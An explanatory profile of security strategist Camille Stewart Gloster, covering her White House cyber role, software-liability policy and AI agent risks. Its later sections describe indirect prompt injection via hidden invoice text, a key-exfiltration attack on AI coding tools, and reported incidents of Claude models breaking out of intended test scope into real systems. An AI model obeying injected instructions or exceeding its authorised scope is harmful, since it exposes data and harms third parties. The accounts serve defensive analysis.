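# Camille Stewart Gloster on AI security, cyber policy and the cyber workforce

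## Camille Stewart Gloster's career and the White House cyber office

Camille Stewart Gloster is an American lawyer and security strategist. From August 2022 to April 2024 she served as the first Deputy National Cyber Director for Technology and Ecosystem Security. The post is in the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that advises the US president on cybersecurity and coordinates national cyber strategy. She has argued that technology makers should bear more of the burden of securing their products, that organizations should secure and govern AI systems before giving them authority, and that the security workforce should draw on a wider range of people.

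Stewart Gloster's views carry weight largely because of where she has worked. She has advised on policy at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), set security policy for Google's app store and helped write federal strategy. *Camille Stewart Gloster*, a profile in the federal technology trade outlet FedScoop, describes her as "already a big name in cybersecurity" before the White House appointed her. Her legal training shows in her arguments, which are more often about who has the duty, power or incentive to fix a weakness than about how to engineer the fix.

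### From law school to Google

Stewart Gloster earned her law degree in 2011, according to *Pursuing Purpose*, a magazine profile from American University, which she attended. Her biography at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank she advises, lists early work on Capitol Hill and at Cyveillance, a threat intelligence company. She joined DHS during the Obama administration as a senior policy adviser on cyber, infrastructure and resilience. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports that she worked there for more than a year. She then moved to the consultancy Deloitte, where she worked on cybersecurity, election security and scouting new technology, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

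Stewart Gloster was Google's Head of Security Policy and Election Integrity for Google Play and Android, then its Global Head of Product Security Strategy, according to *Camille Stewart*, her contributor page on the law and policy site Just Security. By her own account, the first job also included policy on manipulated media, and the second covered security priorities across Alphabet, Google's parent company. App developers must meet Google's conditions to get into Google Play, so she had worked inside a company that sets security terms for other people's software well before she argued that such companies should do more.

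### Technology sales in the bankruptcy courts

The fullest record of her reasoning before she held high office is a law journal article about bankruptcy, published under the name Camille Stewart. Stewart (2020), in *Full Court Press*, argued that foreign states, above all China, were using US bankruptcy proceedings to obtain technology with military or intelligence value. The article grew out of a project she led at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The *op-eds* page of her website dates it to July 2019, but the journal's copyright date is 2020.

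The usual safeguard against such purchases is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). JD Supra's *Unsheathing its Sword*, a legal briefing, describes it as a nine-member committee of government agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews certain foreign investments for their effect on national security. In 2018 Congress passed a law that expressly allows the committee to review bankruptcy sales. Stewart considered the law necessary but too weak by itself because of the incentives of the people in the courtroom. The bankrupt company and its buyer want to close the deal, and creditors want as much money as possible, soon. A losing American bidder might welcome a review but would probably lack the legal standing to seek one. She added that the authorities did not routinely punish companies that failed to file with CFIUS.

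A foreign rival could also learn a lot from a bankruptcy without buying anything. Bankrupt companies must file schedules of their assets, contracts and leases. Creditors may question them about their affairs, and almost anyone can ask to see many of the filings. Export controls offered only partial protection, because exporters can classify their own products and may make mistakes, and a start-up's newest technology may not yet be on any control list.

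She proposed giving bankruptcy judges some training so they would know when to demand proof of a CFIUS or export review, when to examine sensitive evidence in private, and whom to call in the executive branch. She also proposed a new kind of secrecy order, modeled loosely on the orders that restrict publication of sensitive patent applications, and a database that would use machine learning to compare the technology in a case with the government's criteria for sensitive emerging technologies. She acknowledged that training would not turn judges into national security experts and that their continuing education is mostly voluntary.

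The cases she relied on support the argument unevenly. In 2017 Avatar Integrated Systems, whose major shareholder was a Chinese steel magnate's Hong Kong company, bought the assets of ATopTech, a bankrupt maker of chip-design software. Synopsys, a competitor and creditor, had demanded information and cited CFIUS concerns. Avatar won a protective order that blocked the requests, and the sale went through without a review. In her other main example, the Chinese auto-parts maker Wanxiang dropped a $465 million plan to buy 80 percent of the battery company A123 Systems after members of Congress objected and it became clear that the deal would need a CFIUS filing. A123 then went bankrupt, and Wanxiang beat an American bidder to its assets at auction.

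CFIUS eventually approved both purchases, as Stewart acknowledges (for ATopTech, in a footnote). The cases therefore show that a buyer can reach the assets before the reviewers do, or return through an auction after a failed bid, but not that the United States lost technology its reviewers wanted to keep. Stewart raises the possibility that bankruptcy sales get a gentler review only as a hypothetical, and the suggestion that Wanxiang foresaw an advantage in bankruptcy rests on unnamed experts at a confidential roundtable. The ATopTech case also complicates her proposal that judges use protective orders, among other tools, because the foreign-backed buyer used one to block questions about national security.

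Her better evidence comes from two bankruptcies in which the court or the parties took CFIUS review into account. When the telecommunications company Global Crossing tried to leave bankruptcy by selling itself to two foreign buyers, the prospect of a CFIUS review led the Hong Kong buyer to withdraw. In the bankruptcy of the airbag maker Takata, the court, the parties and CFIUS worked out a plan that resolved the objections to a sale to a Chinese-owned company. Both cases suggest that an alert court can make a difference, which is the core of her proposal. She offers less on the drawbacks of secrecy. She cites the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees criminal defendants a public trial, to support the openness of courts, but does not ask what open proceedings do for the creditors and bidders in a bankruptcy.

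In early 2020 she and the trade lawyer Giovanna Cinelli took a narrower version to the federal judiciary. They acknowledged that public access to the courts serves a strong purpose, but asked for three changes to bankruptcy procedure: industry codes and export classifications for every technology at issue in a case, guidance to judges on private review of sensitive evidence, and wider use of protective orders. They admitted that companies choose their own industry codes, and that new Treasury rules were already moving from those codes toward export-control standards. A New York court had already used a protective order to limit the circulation of export-controlled information in the bankruptcy of the satellite company Iridium.

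One part of her complaint is now somewhat weaker, because companies that ignore the system have more to fear than they did in 2019. The US government went to court to enforce a July 2025 order requiring the Chinese company Suirui to give up Jupiter, whose technology US defense and intelligence agencies use. The law firm Freshfields reported that the court agreed to put a receiver in control of Jupiter while the case continues. But Suirui already owned Jupiter when the order was issued, and Stewart had warned that a review after a sale may come too late because the buyer has already seen the technology.

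### What ONCD is and what it can order

ONCD was very new when Stewart Gloster joined it. Congress created the office in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, and Axios' *White House cyber office taps Google exec* (2022) put its staff at roughly 50 people a year after it opened. The statute makes the director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy. It also requires the director to coordinate how federal agencies carry out that strategy and to review whether their budget proposals fit it.

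The director has very little power to give orders. The same statute does not change any agency head's authority, and it does not let the director control criminal investigations, military operations or intelligence activities. ONCD cannot fine software companies or write binding rules for them. It can publish a strategy asking technology makers to take on more responsibility, but it relies on Congress, regulators and the agencies that buy software to make them do so. A deputy director works within the same limits, so Stewart Gloster's influence depended on persuading people in other agencies and in industry.

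She served under four heads of the office, two of them acting. Chris Inglis, the first national cyber director, brought her in. Kemba Walden was acting director for most of 2023, and Drenan Dudley filled in for a few weeks after Walden left that November. Harry Coker, whom the Senate confirmed in December 2023, was director when Stewart Gloster left.

The White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Camille Stewart Gloster* (2022) described her remit as the security and development of the national cyber ecosystem "across people, processes, and technology". The "ecosystem security" in her title means the security of technology together with the people, supply chains and rules around it. A company can buy well-made software and still be insecure if its staff lack training, its supplier has a weak point or nobody has a duty to repair a known flaw. In the American University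 profile, Stewart Gloster called cybersecurity a matter of "technology, people, and doctrine".

Just Security lists the four main subjects in her portfolio as technology, supply chains, data security, and the cyber workforce and education. Potomac Officers Club's *Deputy National Cyber Director Set to Leave White House* adds emerging technology and the Open Source Software Security Initiative, which dealt with freely shared code that companies and governments build into their own systems. DFRLab's *The White House’s new deputy cyber director* (2022), an account of a talk she gave in her first months, describes an agenda that ran from regional cybersecurity to quantum computing and blockchain, which was a lot for an office of about 50 people.

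Her share of the office's output is harder to establish. Government Technology's *Camille Stewart Gloster Leaves Federal Cyber Role* credits her with leading the work on the National Cyber Workforce and Education Strategy, ONCD's July 2023 plan for cyber skills and hiring. It also says she helped draft the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI and a national strategy on technical standards. Coker's farewell statement, which MeriTalk printed, says she helped write the workforce strategy and championed products that are "secure by design", meaning that the maker builds in security from the start so customers need not add it later. A director's tribute to a departing deputy is likely to be generous. "Helped draft" could also mean anything from writing a chapter to commenting on a draft, and many agencies contribute to a national strategy. Because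 these documents set out the administration's position, her speeches and signed articles are a safer guide to her own views.

Stewart Gloster held her White House post from August 1, 2022 to April 9, 2024, a little over 20 months. Axios gave the start date when it broke the news of her hiring. MeriTalk reported that she would step down on Tuesday, April 9, and Dimolfetta (2024), *White House deputy national cyber director to step down next week*, is dated April 4, 2024, so accounts that end her service in 2023 are mistaken. She was in the post when the administration published both of its cyber strategies, and she left a little over eight months after the second.

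### Work since April 2024

By April 23, 2024, New America had announced in *Camille Stewart Gloster Returns to #ShareTheMicInCyber* (2024) that she would advise the fellowship that grew out of #ShareTheMicInCyber, a campaign she had co-founded for diversity in cybersecurity. She is also a non-resident senior fellow at New York University's law school, according to the website of its Reiss Center on Law and Security.

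She works mainly through CAS Strategies, which she founded and runs. The *Community & Advocacy* page of her website describes it as "a think tank and advisory firm", and her biography on the same site advertises "bespoke advice" for clients on emerging technology and cybersecurity. CAS Strategies both publishes views on policy and earns fees from clients.

The evidence for two further roles is her own account. In *Camille Stewart Gloster*, her listing on Intro, a marketplace for paid calls with experts, she describes herself as a former Senior Director for AI and Resilience Services at the security company CrowdStrike. She says she built its AI Security Services program and co-authored its enterprise AI strategy. CrowdStrike does advertise the program, which assesses where a customer uses AI and what could go wrong with it, and advises on using AI in the customer's own security team, but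 the announcement does not name her.

She also lists herself as Chief AI Strategist for the Data & Trust Alliance. SYPartners' *Saira Jesani*, a profile of the group's executive director, uses its newer name, the Data & Trusted AI Alliance, and describes it as a coalition of 29 organizations, including IBM, Nike and Walmart, that develops practices for responsible data and AI. Tech Policy Press' *Pinal Shah* lists Shah as both a senior adviser at CAS Strategies and a senior director at the Alliance, which makes Stewart Gloster's claimed role more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

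Much of this recent work concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools, data and accounts to carry out tasks with some independence. An agent might read a customer's complaint, look up the order and issue the refund. A chatbot that only drafts an email is not an agent in this sense. To log in, an agent needs a non-human identity, the security term for an account or credential used by software rather than a person. Programs used non-human identities long before AI agents existed, for example to fetch records from a database overnight. But a program like that follows the same steps every night, whereas an agent may choose its own steps, using whatever access its account allows. CrowdStrike's announcement lists agents with privileged access among the new risks its services address.

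Stewart Gloster has written a book on the subject, *The Insider You Built*, and discussed it in October 2026 on the Brookings podcast *Addressing 'insider' AI agents with Camille Stewart Gloster*. The publisher's description presents agents as a new kind of insider, meaning software that a company trusts to act on its behalf. It also states that 79 percent of executives report agents already at work in their organizations, and that few companies have a framework for governing them. Interpreting the 79 percent figure requires knowing who surveyed the executives and what counted as an agent.

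She now sells advice on the risks she describes. On Intro, a 15-minute video call with her costs $250 and a monthly advisory subscription costs $1,350, with AI governance among the subjects on offer. This is not unusual in a field where experts move between government, vendors and consulting, and it does not make her wrong. She published her bankruptcy article before her White House post and promoted secure design as a public official, so her present business cannot explain those positions. But her book on agents came out while she was charging clients for guidance on the same problem, so her estimates of the problem's size and urgency need support from people who do not earn fees from it.

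## Her case for moving the security burden to technology makers

The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023), released while Stewart Gloster was at ONCD, argues for moving more of the security burden to technology makers. She helped draft it and kept defending its argument after she left government.

### The argument in the 2023 strategy

The argument starts with users such as individuals, small businesses and local governments, who have little money or time for security. Yet a mistake by one of them can give an attacker a way into systems on which many others depend. The White House wrote that an "errant click on a suspicious link should not have national security consequences." Users can still protect themselves to a degree. On SpyCast's *Cybersecurity in The White House* (2024), a podcast interview three months after she left ONCD, Stewart Gloster said that a few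 habits could stop roughly 80 percent of threats, such as installing updates and using multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. But both habits depend on the maker, who has to write the updates and offer the second login step.

The next premise is that makers can prevent flaws with less work than customers need to deal with them. The strategy's chapter on market forces gives no cost estimates, but an example shows why the claim is plausible. Suppose a company sells a file-sharing program to 20,000 organizations, and a programming error lets strangers read private files. The company could have found and fixed the error before release with 1,000 hours of work. After release, every customer has to test and install a patch. If that takes each customer three hours, the total is 60,000 hours, and if one customer in twenty misses the notice, 1,000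 organizations stay exposed.

These numbers are invented, but the comparison applies to any widely used product. If prevention takes the maker M hours and patching takes each of N customers C hours, prevention takes less work overall whenever M is less than N × C, even without counting the damage from attacks. But the customers do the patching, so the maker compares M with L, its own expected loss from shipping the flaw. If L is the equivalent of 200 hours in support calls and lost sales, shipping the flawed program is more profitable. The White House added that software makers can use their market position to disclaim all liability by contract, which keeps L low.

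The remedy is to raise L. The administration said it would work with Congress on a law that would make software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions and prevent those with market power from disclaiming all liability. A safe harbor would protect companies that follow good practice, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Secure Software Development Framework. In the example, L would rise for a maker that skipped the 1,000 hours of work and fall for one that did it. The administration also planned milder measures, including security conditions in federal contracts and labels that let shoppers compare the security of connected devices such as baby monitors.

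A maker that practices security by design would run the checks that catch the file-sharing error before release. Security by default means shipping a product with its safest settings on. The program might come with public sharing turned off and multi-factor authentication required, so that a small firm with no security staff gets the protection without changing any settings.

The choice of programming language is another design decision that only the maker controls. Some languages let a program read or write memory it should not access, and customers cannot remove the resulting flaws, however careful they are. The White House's *Securing the Open-Source Software Ecosystem* (2024) cites analyses that trace 70 percent or more of the disclosed flaws in leading applications to such memory errors.

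The argument is weaker for software with few customers and for flaws that reasonable testing would not reveal. The White House conceded that even the best security programs cannot prevent every vulnerability.

### How she explains it, and what she did

On SpyCast, Stewart Gloster said that earlier cyber strategies began with adversaries and how to respond to them, while the 2023 strategy began with the digital ecosystem the country wants and how to get there. She had already spoken of an "affirmative vision" at the DFRLab event in December 2022, about three months before the strategy appeared. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since one of the 2023 strategy's five pillars is disrupting attackers.

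She described two shifts. The first moves the burden from small players to large ones, and her example was a cloud provider that supplies security features so that a small business doesn't have to maintain them. The example fits because a provider that runs the software itself can often install a fix for everyone at once. The second shift uses market forces to change companies' goal from being first to market to being secure by design and by default. In the strategy itself, the second shift is broader and covers incentives for many kinds of long-term investment.

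Her host mentioned a former CIA officer's proposal to fine companies a dollar a day for every person whose data they lose. She was wary of treating every breach as proof of fault, because attackers adapt and no organization can stop them all. But she accepted fines as one possible tool, alongside software liability and a federal backstop for cyber insurance, and said that "some kind of regulation or limitations" would be what gets results. Earlier in the interview she had said strict regulation should not hamper innovation. The two remarks are compatible if lawmakers follow her other advice and write laws around what they want to protect, such as privacy, rather than around whichever product is popular at the time.

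She claimed less credit for the cybersecurity strategy than some profiles give her. She called herself the "primary architect" of the workforce strategy, but said only that "we wrote" the cybersecurity strategy, after consulting hundreds of outside experts. FedScoop credits her with a "critical role" in it but does not say what that role was. She had been at ONCD for seven months when the strategy came out.

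Her link to the Open-Source Software Security Initiative is clearer, though Potomac Officers Club lists it among her subjects without saying what she did. ONCD set up the initiative with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. It brought together staff from 14 federal bodies to agree on a common approach to open-source software, which almost every application contains. A flaw in one shared component can therefore expose thousands of products, as Log4Shell did in 2021 through a widely used logging tool.

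The initiative's report for 2023 credits agencies and names no officials. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defense agency within DHS, published an open-source security roadmap. The National Science Foundation invited research proposals, and five agencies jointly asked the public for advice, receiving more than a hundred substantive replies. These were useful preparations, but the report does not measure whether open-source code became safer.

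Her supply chain and standards work is less well documented. The Washington Times (2022) quoted the White House as hoping she would help make the software and hardware supply chain more resilient, and Government Technology says she helped draft the national standards strategy. Neither report identifies a particular supply chain rule or technical standard as her work. Standards matter to the liability argument because a court or regulator needs an agreed idea of good practice before it can call a company careless.

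CISA ran the best-known secure-by-design program. MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST* names Bob Lord, Lauren Zabierek and Jack Cable as the program's leaders. Stewart Gloster knew Zabierek well, having founded #ShareTheMicInCyber with her, but did not run the program herself. Coker's praise for Stewart Gloster's support of secure products is consistent with her promoting, as a White House official, a policy that another agency carried out.

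She viewed the strategy's first year favorably. According to New America's *Recapping the National Cybersecurity Strategy One Year Out* (2024), she credited cooperation with industry for making policy more practical, and hoped that an upcoming State Department strategy would fill a gap in work with foreign partners. New America hosted the talk and she advises one of its fellowships, so its summary is a friendly account of how she saw her own office's work.

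### Objections to the shift

Liability could slow innovation, because a company that fears lawsuits may delay a release or spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. A start-up can afford this less easily than a large company. The safe harbor was the administration's answer, but its value depends on the drafting, since companies will not know when they have done enough if the standard is vague, and may stop thinking about security once they complete the list if it is a fixed one. The Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) traces decades of argument over such choices. Schneier, who has advocated vendor liability since at least 2003, welcomed the proposal in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) but warned that the hard parts of any strategy are details such as who pays and who verifies the work.

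Both sides have used car analogies. Sidley's *Biden Administration Announces National Cybersecurity Strategy* reports that officials compared the shift to putting seatbelts in cars, which moved a burden from the driver to the manufacturer. A reader replied to Schneier's post with the example of a stolen car, where most people would blame the thief. Software resembles both cases. An attacker causes the harm deliberately, but a manufacturer whose locks all open with the same key would still be partly responsible. A duty to take reasonable precautions fits these facts better than automatic liability for every break-in, and it is also what the strategy proposed.

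A second worry is that liability could fall on volunteers who write open-source code and could never pay damages. The strategy excluded open-source developers whose components are built into a company's commercial product. The Congressional Research Service, in *The National Cybersecurity Strategy*, describes the aim as holding the "final assembler" responsible, which puts the duty on a company that earns money from the code. This does not settle who is responsible when an organization downloads a free program and uses it directly. Assemblers would also need to know what is in their products, and the White House acknowledged in its open-source report that the components are hard for end users to identify.

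Voluntary pledges avoid these legal problems, but companies are not required to keep them. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that Lord and Zabierek helped persuade hundreds of companies to promise safer products. Customers can hold a company to a public promise, and it can start sooner than a law. However, the companies most likely to sign may be those that already take security seriously, and careless competitors can decline. Stewart Gloster's remarks about regulation suggest that she did not think promises would be enough.

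The liability proposal also needed Congress to pass a law, as the administration acknowledged from the start, but Congress had not done so when Biden left office. The plan's strongest measure therefore never took effect, and there is no American evidence on whether it would have made software safer or slowed its makers down.

### What survived in 2025 and 2026

Without a liability law, federal purchasing was the main way to put pressure on makers. OMB had told agencies to collect signed forms in which software suppliers attested that they followed secure development practices. Four days before leaving office, Biden went further with the order *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025). In *White House Executive Order Seeks to Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity*, the law firm Jenner & Block singled out the order's plan for a system to validate suppliers' practices,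 so that the government would no longer have to rely on their own statements.

President Trump's June 2025 order, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, deleted the plan to check suppliers, which would leave makers under less pressure to follow security guidance. The order kept much of the technical work. It told NIST to update its secure development framework and work with industry to show how to apply it. It also kept a plan to require a security label, the US Cyber Trust Mark, on consumer connected devices that vendors sell to the government, with a target date of January 4, 2027.

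The signed form then stopped being mandatory. Vought's OMB memo of January 23, 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, withdrew two Biden-era memos and made each agency head responsible for the security of the software and hardware on the agency's network. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes the result as a move away from a standardized, government-wide approach. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) notes that agencies may still use the NIST framework, which had been mandatory.

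OMB's stated reason, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*, was that the old process "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments." The complaint has some merit, because a supplier can sign a form without writing better code. But Biden's last order had tried to address that weakness by checking suppliers' claims, and the new administration dropped the checks before it dropped the form. Vought's memo still accepts the 2023 strategy's premise that agencies must rely on producers to make their products secure, but it puts more of the work on the buyer. If dozens of agencies each examine the same product, they repeat one another's work, much as the 20,000 customers did with the patch.

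The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released in March, starts with adversaries, as Stewart Gloster said earlier strategies did. Its first pillar is about changing adversaries' behavior, and its second promises lighter regulation. The strategy keeps some of the secure-by-design idea by promising technology that protects users' privacy "from design to deployment". On liability, it says only that the administration will "address liability", in a sentence about reducing compliance burdens. That could mean holding careless companies liable or shielding companies from lawsuits, and the context suggests the second. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found that each pillar resembles earlier policy, but noted that the promised action plan had not been released with the strategy.

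According to New America, Stewart Gloster predicted in her spring 2024 talk that a Trump administration would keep the strategies and the main cyber offices but perhaps cut their resources and change priorities. She was right that ONCD would survive and that priorities would shift, but the new administration wrote its own strategy and withdrew the purchasing rules that had supported the 2023 one.

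CISA's program also lost its leaders. Cable left in January 2025, and Lord and Zabierek announced their departures that April. CyberScoop quoted an agency statement that CISA's approach would evolve but that it remained committed to the principles. Lord and Zabierek continued the work at the Institute for Security and Technology, and in November 2026 DiMolfetta reported that they were starting their own organization.

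By then AI tools were finding old flaws quickly, which made it more urgent to decide who should fix them. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, through which Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others jointly find and fix flaws in critical open-source software. This is close to what Stewart Gloster wanted from large companies, although no law requires it. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a central program for sharing and patching flaws that AI discovers (Hale, 2026). Experts told Geller (2026) that the government had promised too much, though the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle addresses flaws in products already in use, whereas the 2023 strategy aimed to give makers a reason to prevent them.

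Europe has gone further in imposing binding duties on makers. Manufacturers' reporting duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, according to SAFECode's *CRA Reporting Begins 11 September 2026* (2026). They apply to American companies that sell covered products there, whatever Washington decides about liability.

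## Her views on securing AI and on AI in cyber attack and defense

A year after leaving government, Stewart Gloster applied her argument about the security burden to AI. In *Why Small Businesses Must Not Get Left Behind In The AI Boom* (2025), she and Afua Bruce, who advises organizations on technology and social impact, argued that large companies should help small ones adopt AI safely.

### Help for small firms

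In the article, Stewart Gloster and Bruce argue that a small firm that does not use AI well will lose ground to rivals that do, but can seldom afford people who know how to secure the tools. Cheap tools may also be unsafe. They give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose products they call affordable but weak on security and privacy. Small firms also belong to larger firms' supply chains, so their weaknesses can spread. Stewart Gloster and Bruce conclude that large companies, especially AI providers and investors, should devote resources to training and supporting small ones.

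The evidence on competition is thin. The authors cite a study in which small businesses with generative AI were 45 percent more likely to fill open jobs, but growth may explain both the hiring and the use of AI. They also cite a survey in which only one in ten small and medium-sized firms in countries such as Britain, Ireland and Canada regularly used AI tools. Most such firms were therefore still doing business without regularly using AI in 2025, and the claim that they would need it was a forecast.

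The supply chain point holds only for some small firms. A bookkeeping firm that keeps a client's payroll file can expose the client, while a bakery that delivers lunch to the client's office probably can't.

Even where the danger is real, large firms may not pay to reduce it. Suppose the bookkeeper has 50 large clients, and training its staff to use AI safely would cost $20,000 and save each client an expected $1,000 in losses. The training is worth $50,000 to the clients together, but no single client gains enough to pay for it. A client can also write security demands into its contract and leave the bookkeeper to pay for meeting them. A shared fund would help, though companies could still decline to contribute. The authors' model for the fund is the Cyber Readiness Institute, a company-backed nonprofit that gives small firms free security tools.

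AI providers have a more direct motive, because small firms are potential customers. But a provider's free course is likely to teach its own product, and the authors complain that much existing free training does not help small firms buy and set up AI safely. They also ask for AI that is secure by design and default.

The article describes only a small role for government. Timothy Haugh, a former head of the National Security Agency, told an audience that AI-assisted attacks would hit under-resourced sectors hardest and require federal intervention, Axios reported. Stewart Gloster has since called for public money too, asking in a February 2026 interview how the federal government would fund the states as they took over more cybersecurity work.

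Her firm made a similar argument about countries. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, CAS Strategies helped bring together decision makers from 12 countries of the "Global Majority", a term for Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The resulting report, summarized on the firm's *Newsroom* page, proposed a mechanism for investing in AI infrastructure. That month, she told staff at the law firm Foley that leaving out underrepresented countries and businesses creates threats "we don't understand", according to Foley.

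### AI agents as holders of credentials

The February 2026 interview, Data Security Decoded's *The Real Risks of Agentic AI in the Enterprise* (2026), is also her fullest public explanation of the risks of AI agents. The data security company Rubrik sponsors the podcast.

She began with stolen logins. Many companies rely on software that watches their computers for malware and unusual activity, but an intruder with a valid password looks much like an employee. "Identity is the attack surface now," she said. Forrester's *RSAC 2026*, an analyst firm's account of a large security conference, likewise attributes many breaches to problems such as stolen credentials and easily guessed passwords. IBM lists the abuse of valid accounts among the top ways intruders get in.

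Stewart Gloster cited an unnamed industry report that non-human identities outnumber people by 82 to 1. CrowdStrike's *Beyond IAM and PAM* puts the ratio at between 25 and 50 to 1 in many organizations. The ratio depends on what is counted, and CrowdStrike sells tools for managing these identities. Both figures include ordinary programs, so neither measures how many AI agents are in use.

Her first remedy is multi-factor authentication, which she said fewer than half of organizations had adopted. It does not stop every theft. Under a common standard called OAuth, a person logs in once and the system issues a token, a digital pass that lets one application open another without asking for the password again. A thief who copies the token after the login can use it without going through multi-factor authentication. She therefore recommends conditional access, meaning rules that allow or deny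 each request based on its circumstances. For example, an email login might open the company calendar but not the customer database.

During a campaign in August 2025, for example, the security company Darktrace saw a login to a customer's account from an unfamiliar address while the account's user was active somewhere else. The login came through Drift, an application connected to the customer's Salesforce system. A rule that compared the two locations could have blocked the request or required further proof.

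An AI system may hold information from many parts of a company in one place, so a thief who reaches it no longer has to search the network. An AI agent may also use access that everyone has forgotten. Stewart Gloster observed that companies often leave old permissions in place because they can rely on people not to go back to a system they no longer need. An agent lacks that context. She advises treating agents as "identities or employees" that make decisions, and warns that they can be an insider risk.

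Suppose a company has an AI agent check suppliers' invoices using the account of a finance worker who moved over from payroll three years ago. The account can still open the payroll folder, though the worker never does. A supplier asks why the company disputed a bill for contract labor. The agent searches everything it can reach, finds what the company pays its own staff for similar work, and replies with a comparison that includes names and salaries. Nobody stole a password, so multi-factor authentication would not have prevented the leak.

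Giving the agent its own account with access only to invoices would have prevented this leak, as would requiring a person to approve any message containing staff records. Green-Manson, a security executive writing in *AI Cyber Magazine*, suggests checking what an AI feature can touch, execute and store, and what it treats as true, before switching it on. Here, checking what the agent could touch would have revealed its access to the payroll folder.

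Choosing the right permissions is harder when an agent's work varies. In Rasmussen's *ADT CISO Tim Rains on why AI agent access is crucial*, Tim Rains, security chief of the alarm company ADT, asks how anyone can work out what privileges an unpredictable agent needs. An agent with too little access stops halfway through its job, while one with too much can again open the payroll folder. Rains favors granting access only when the agent needs it and being able to revoke it quickly.

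The comparison with employees also has limits. Employees know they may lose their jobs or be sued if they leak salaries, but an agent has no career to protect. A company can also run a thousand copies of an agent, all with the same fault.

### The "clean logs" warning

For its Winter 2026 issue, *AI Cyber Magazine* asked 17 experts which AI security surprise they considered inevitable that year. One expert predicted that the biggest failures would come from "authorized agents autonomously combining permitted data and permissions in unforeseen ways", not from hacks, and added, "No exploits. Clean logs. Real harm." The magazine repeated those words in its introduction to that group of answers. Stewart Gloster described the same danger on a podcast when she warned that an agent can amount to an insider risk.

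The payroll leak fits the description. The company's log would show an account opening a folder and then sending an email. The account had permission to do both, and the harm comes from the combination. The log is "clean" only in the sense that no entry breaks a rule, and an investigator who read the entries together could still work out what happened. Her advice on the podcast depends on this, since she wants companies to collect detailed data on how their systems behave and to look for unusual behavior.

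Other contributors to the issue cast doubt on such a sharp distinction between hacks and authorized agents. Diana Kelley, security chief of Noma Security, expects many incidents to involve indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI will read. The supplier in the example could have put tiny white text in its invoice telling the agent to attach the salary file. The log would look the same as it did without an attacker.

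Ari Marzuk, a security researcher, found more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding tools, and every tool he tested was open to the same class of attack. One case involved an ordinary feature of code editors, which automatically fetch a file's formatting rules from a web address named in the file. This is harmless when a person writes the file, but an attacker can trick an AI agent into reading a secret key and writing a file whose web address contains that key. When the editor requests that address, it sends out the key. Marzuk's work supports the warning that permitted actions can combine to cause harm, but his cases begin with an attacker.

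The best-documented failures of 2026 also involved break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' real systems during security tests. Claude was told to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information, and that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the first three cases after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious.

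These incidents are weak support for "no exploits", since the models did break in and the testers had asked for an attack. They better support Stewart Gloster's concern with limits on authority. The models had permission to attack a simulated network, and telling them that they were in a simulation did not keep them inside it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to failures in the company's operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

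The connection mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because in a separate case the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had deliberately given the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards for all these tests, so the results do not show how often an invoice agent in an office would fail. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though it agreed to give METR, an independent research group, wide access to investigate the first four cases.

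In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar draws a lesson similar to Stewart Gloster's. He treats the incidents as failures of containment and argues that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. A properly closed network, one of those basics, would have kept the models away from real targets in the first four cases. The basics help less when an agent needs internet access to do its job, as many business agents do.

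### Attack, defense and the use of force

ONCD faced questions about AI in both cyber attack and defense while Stewart Gloster worked there. In *Tech think tank*, Mitchell (2023) reported that Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation complained that the national strategy mostly ignored how AI could help defense. About six weeks later, Senators Hickenlooper and Tillis (2023) asked the office how to keep attackers from using generative AI. Her website lists her membership of the White House AI Council, but not the positions she took there.

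She has said little in public about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. On the podcast, she said AI helps security teams sort through alerts and logs, but warned that the spread of AI tools was creating "a software quality problem" that would worsen security.

In August 2025, Alexei Bulazel, the senior cyber official on President Trump's National Security Council, told a hacker convention that AI would help defenders more than attackers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *In pitch to hacker community, Trump’s NSC cyber lead says AI key*. A defender can give an AI model a router's source code, ask for every flaw and get patches back, without a team of elite hackers. Bulazel accepted that attackers would write malicious code faster, but doubted that they would keep up with defenders. In a government contest that ended the same week, the winning AI systems patched flaws in 45 minutes on average,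 which supports part of his argument.

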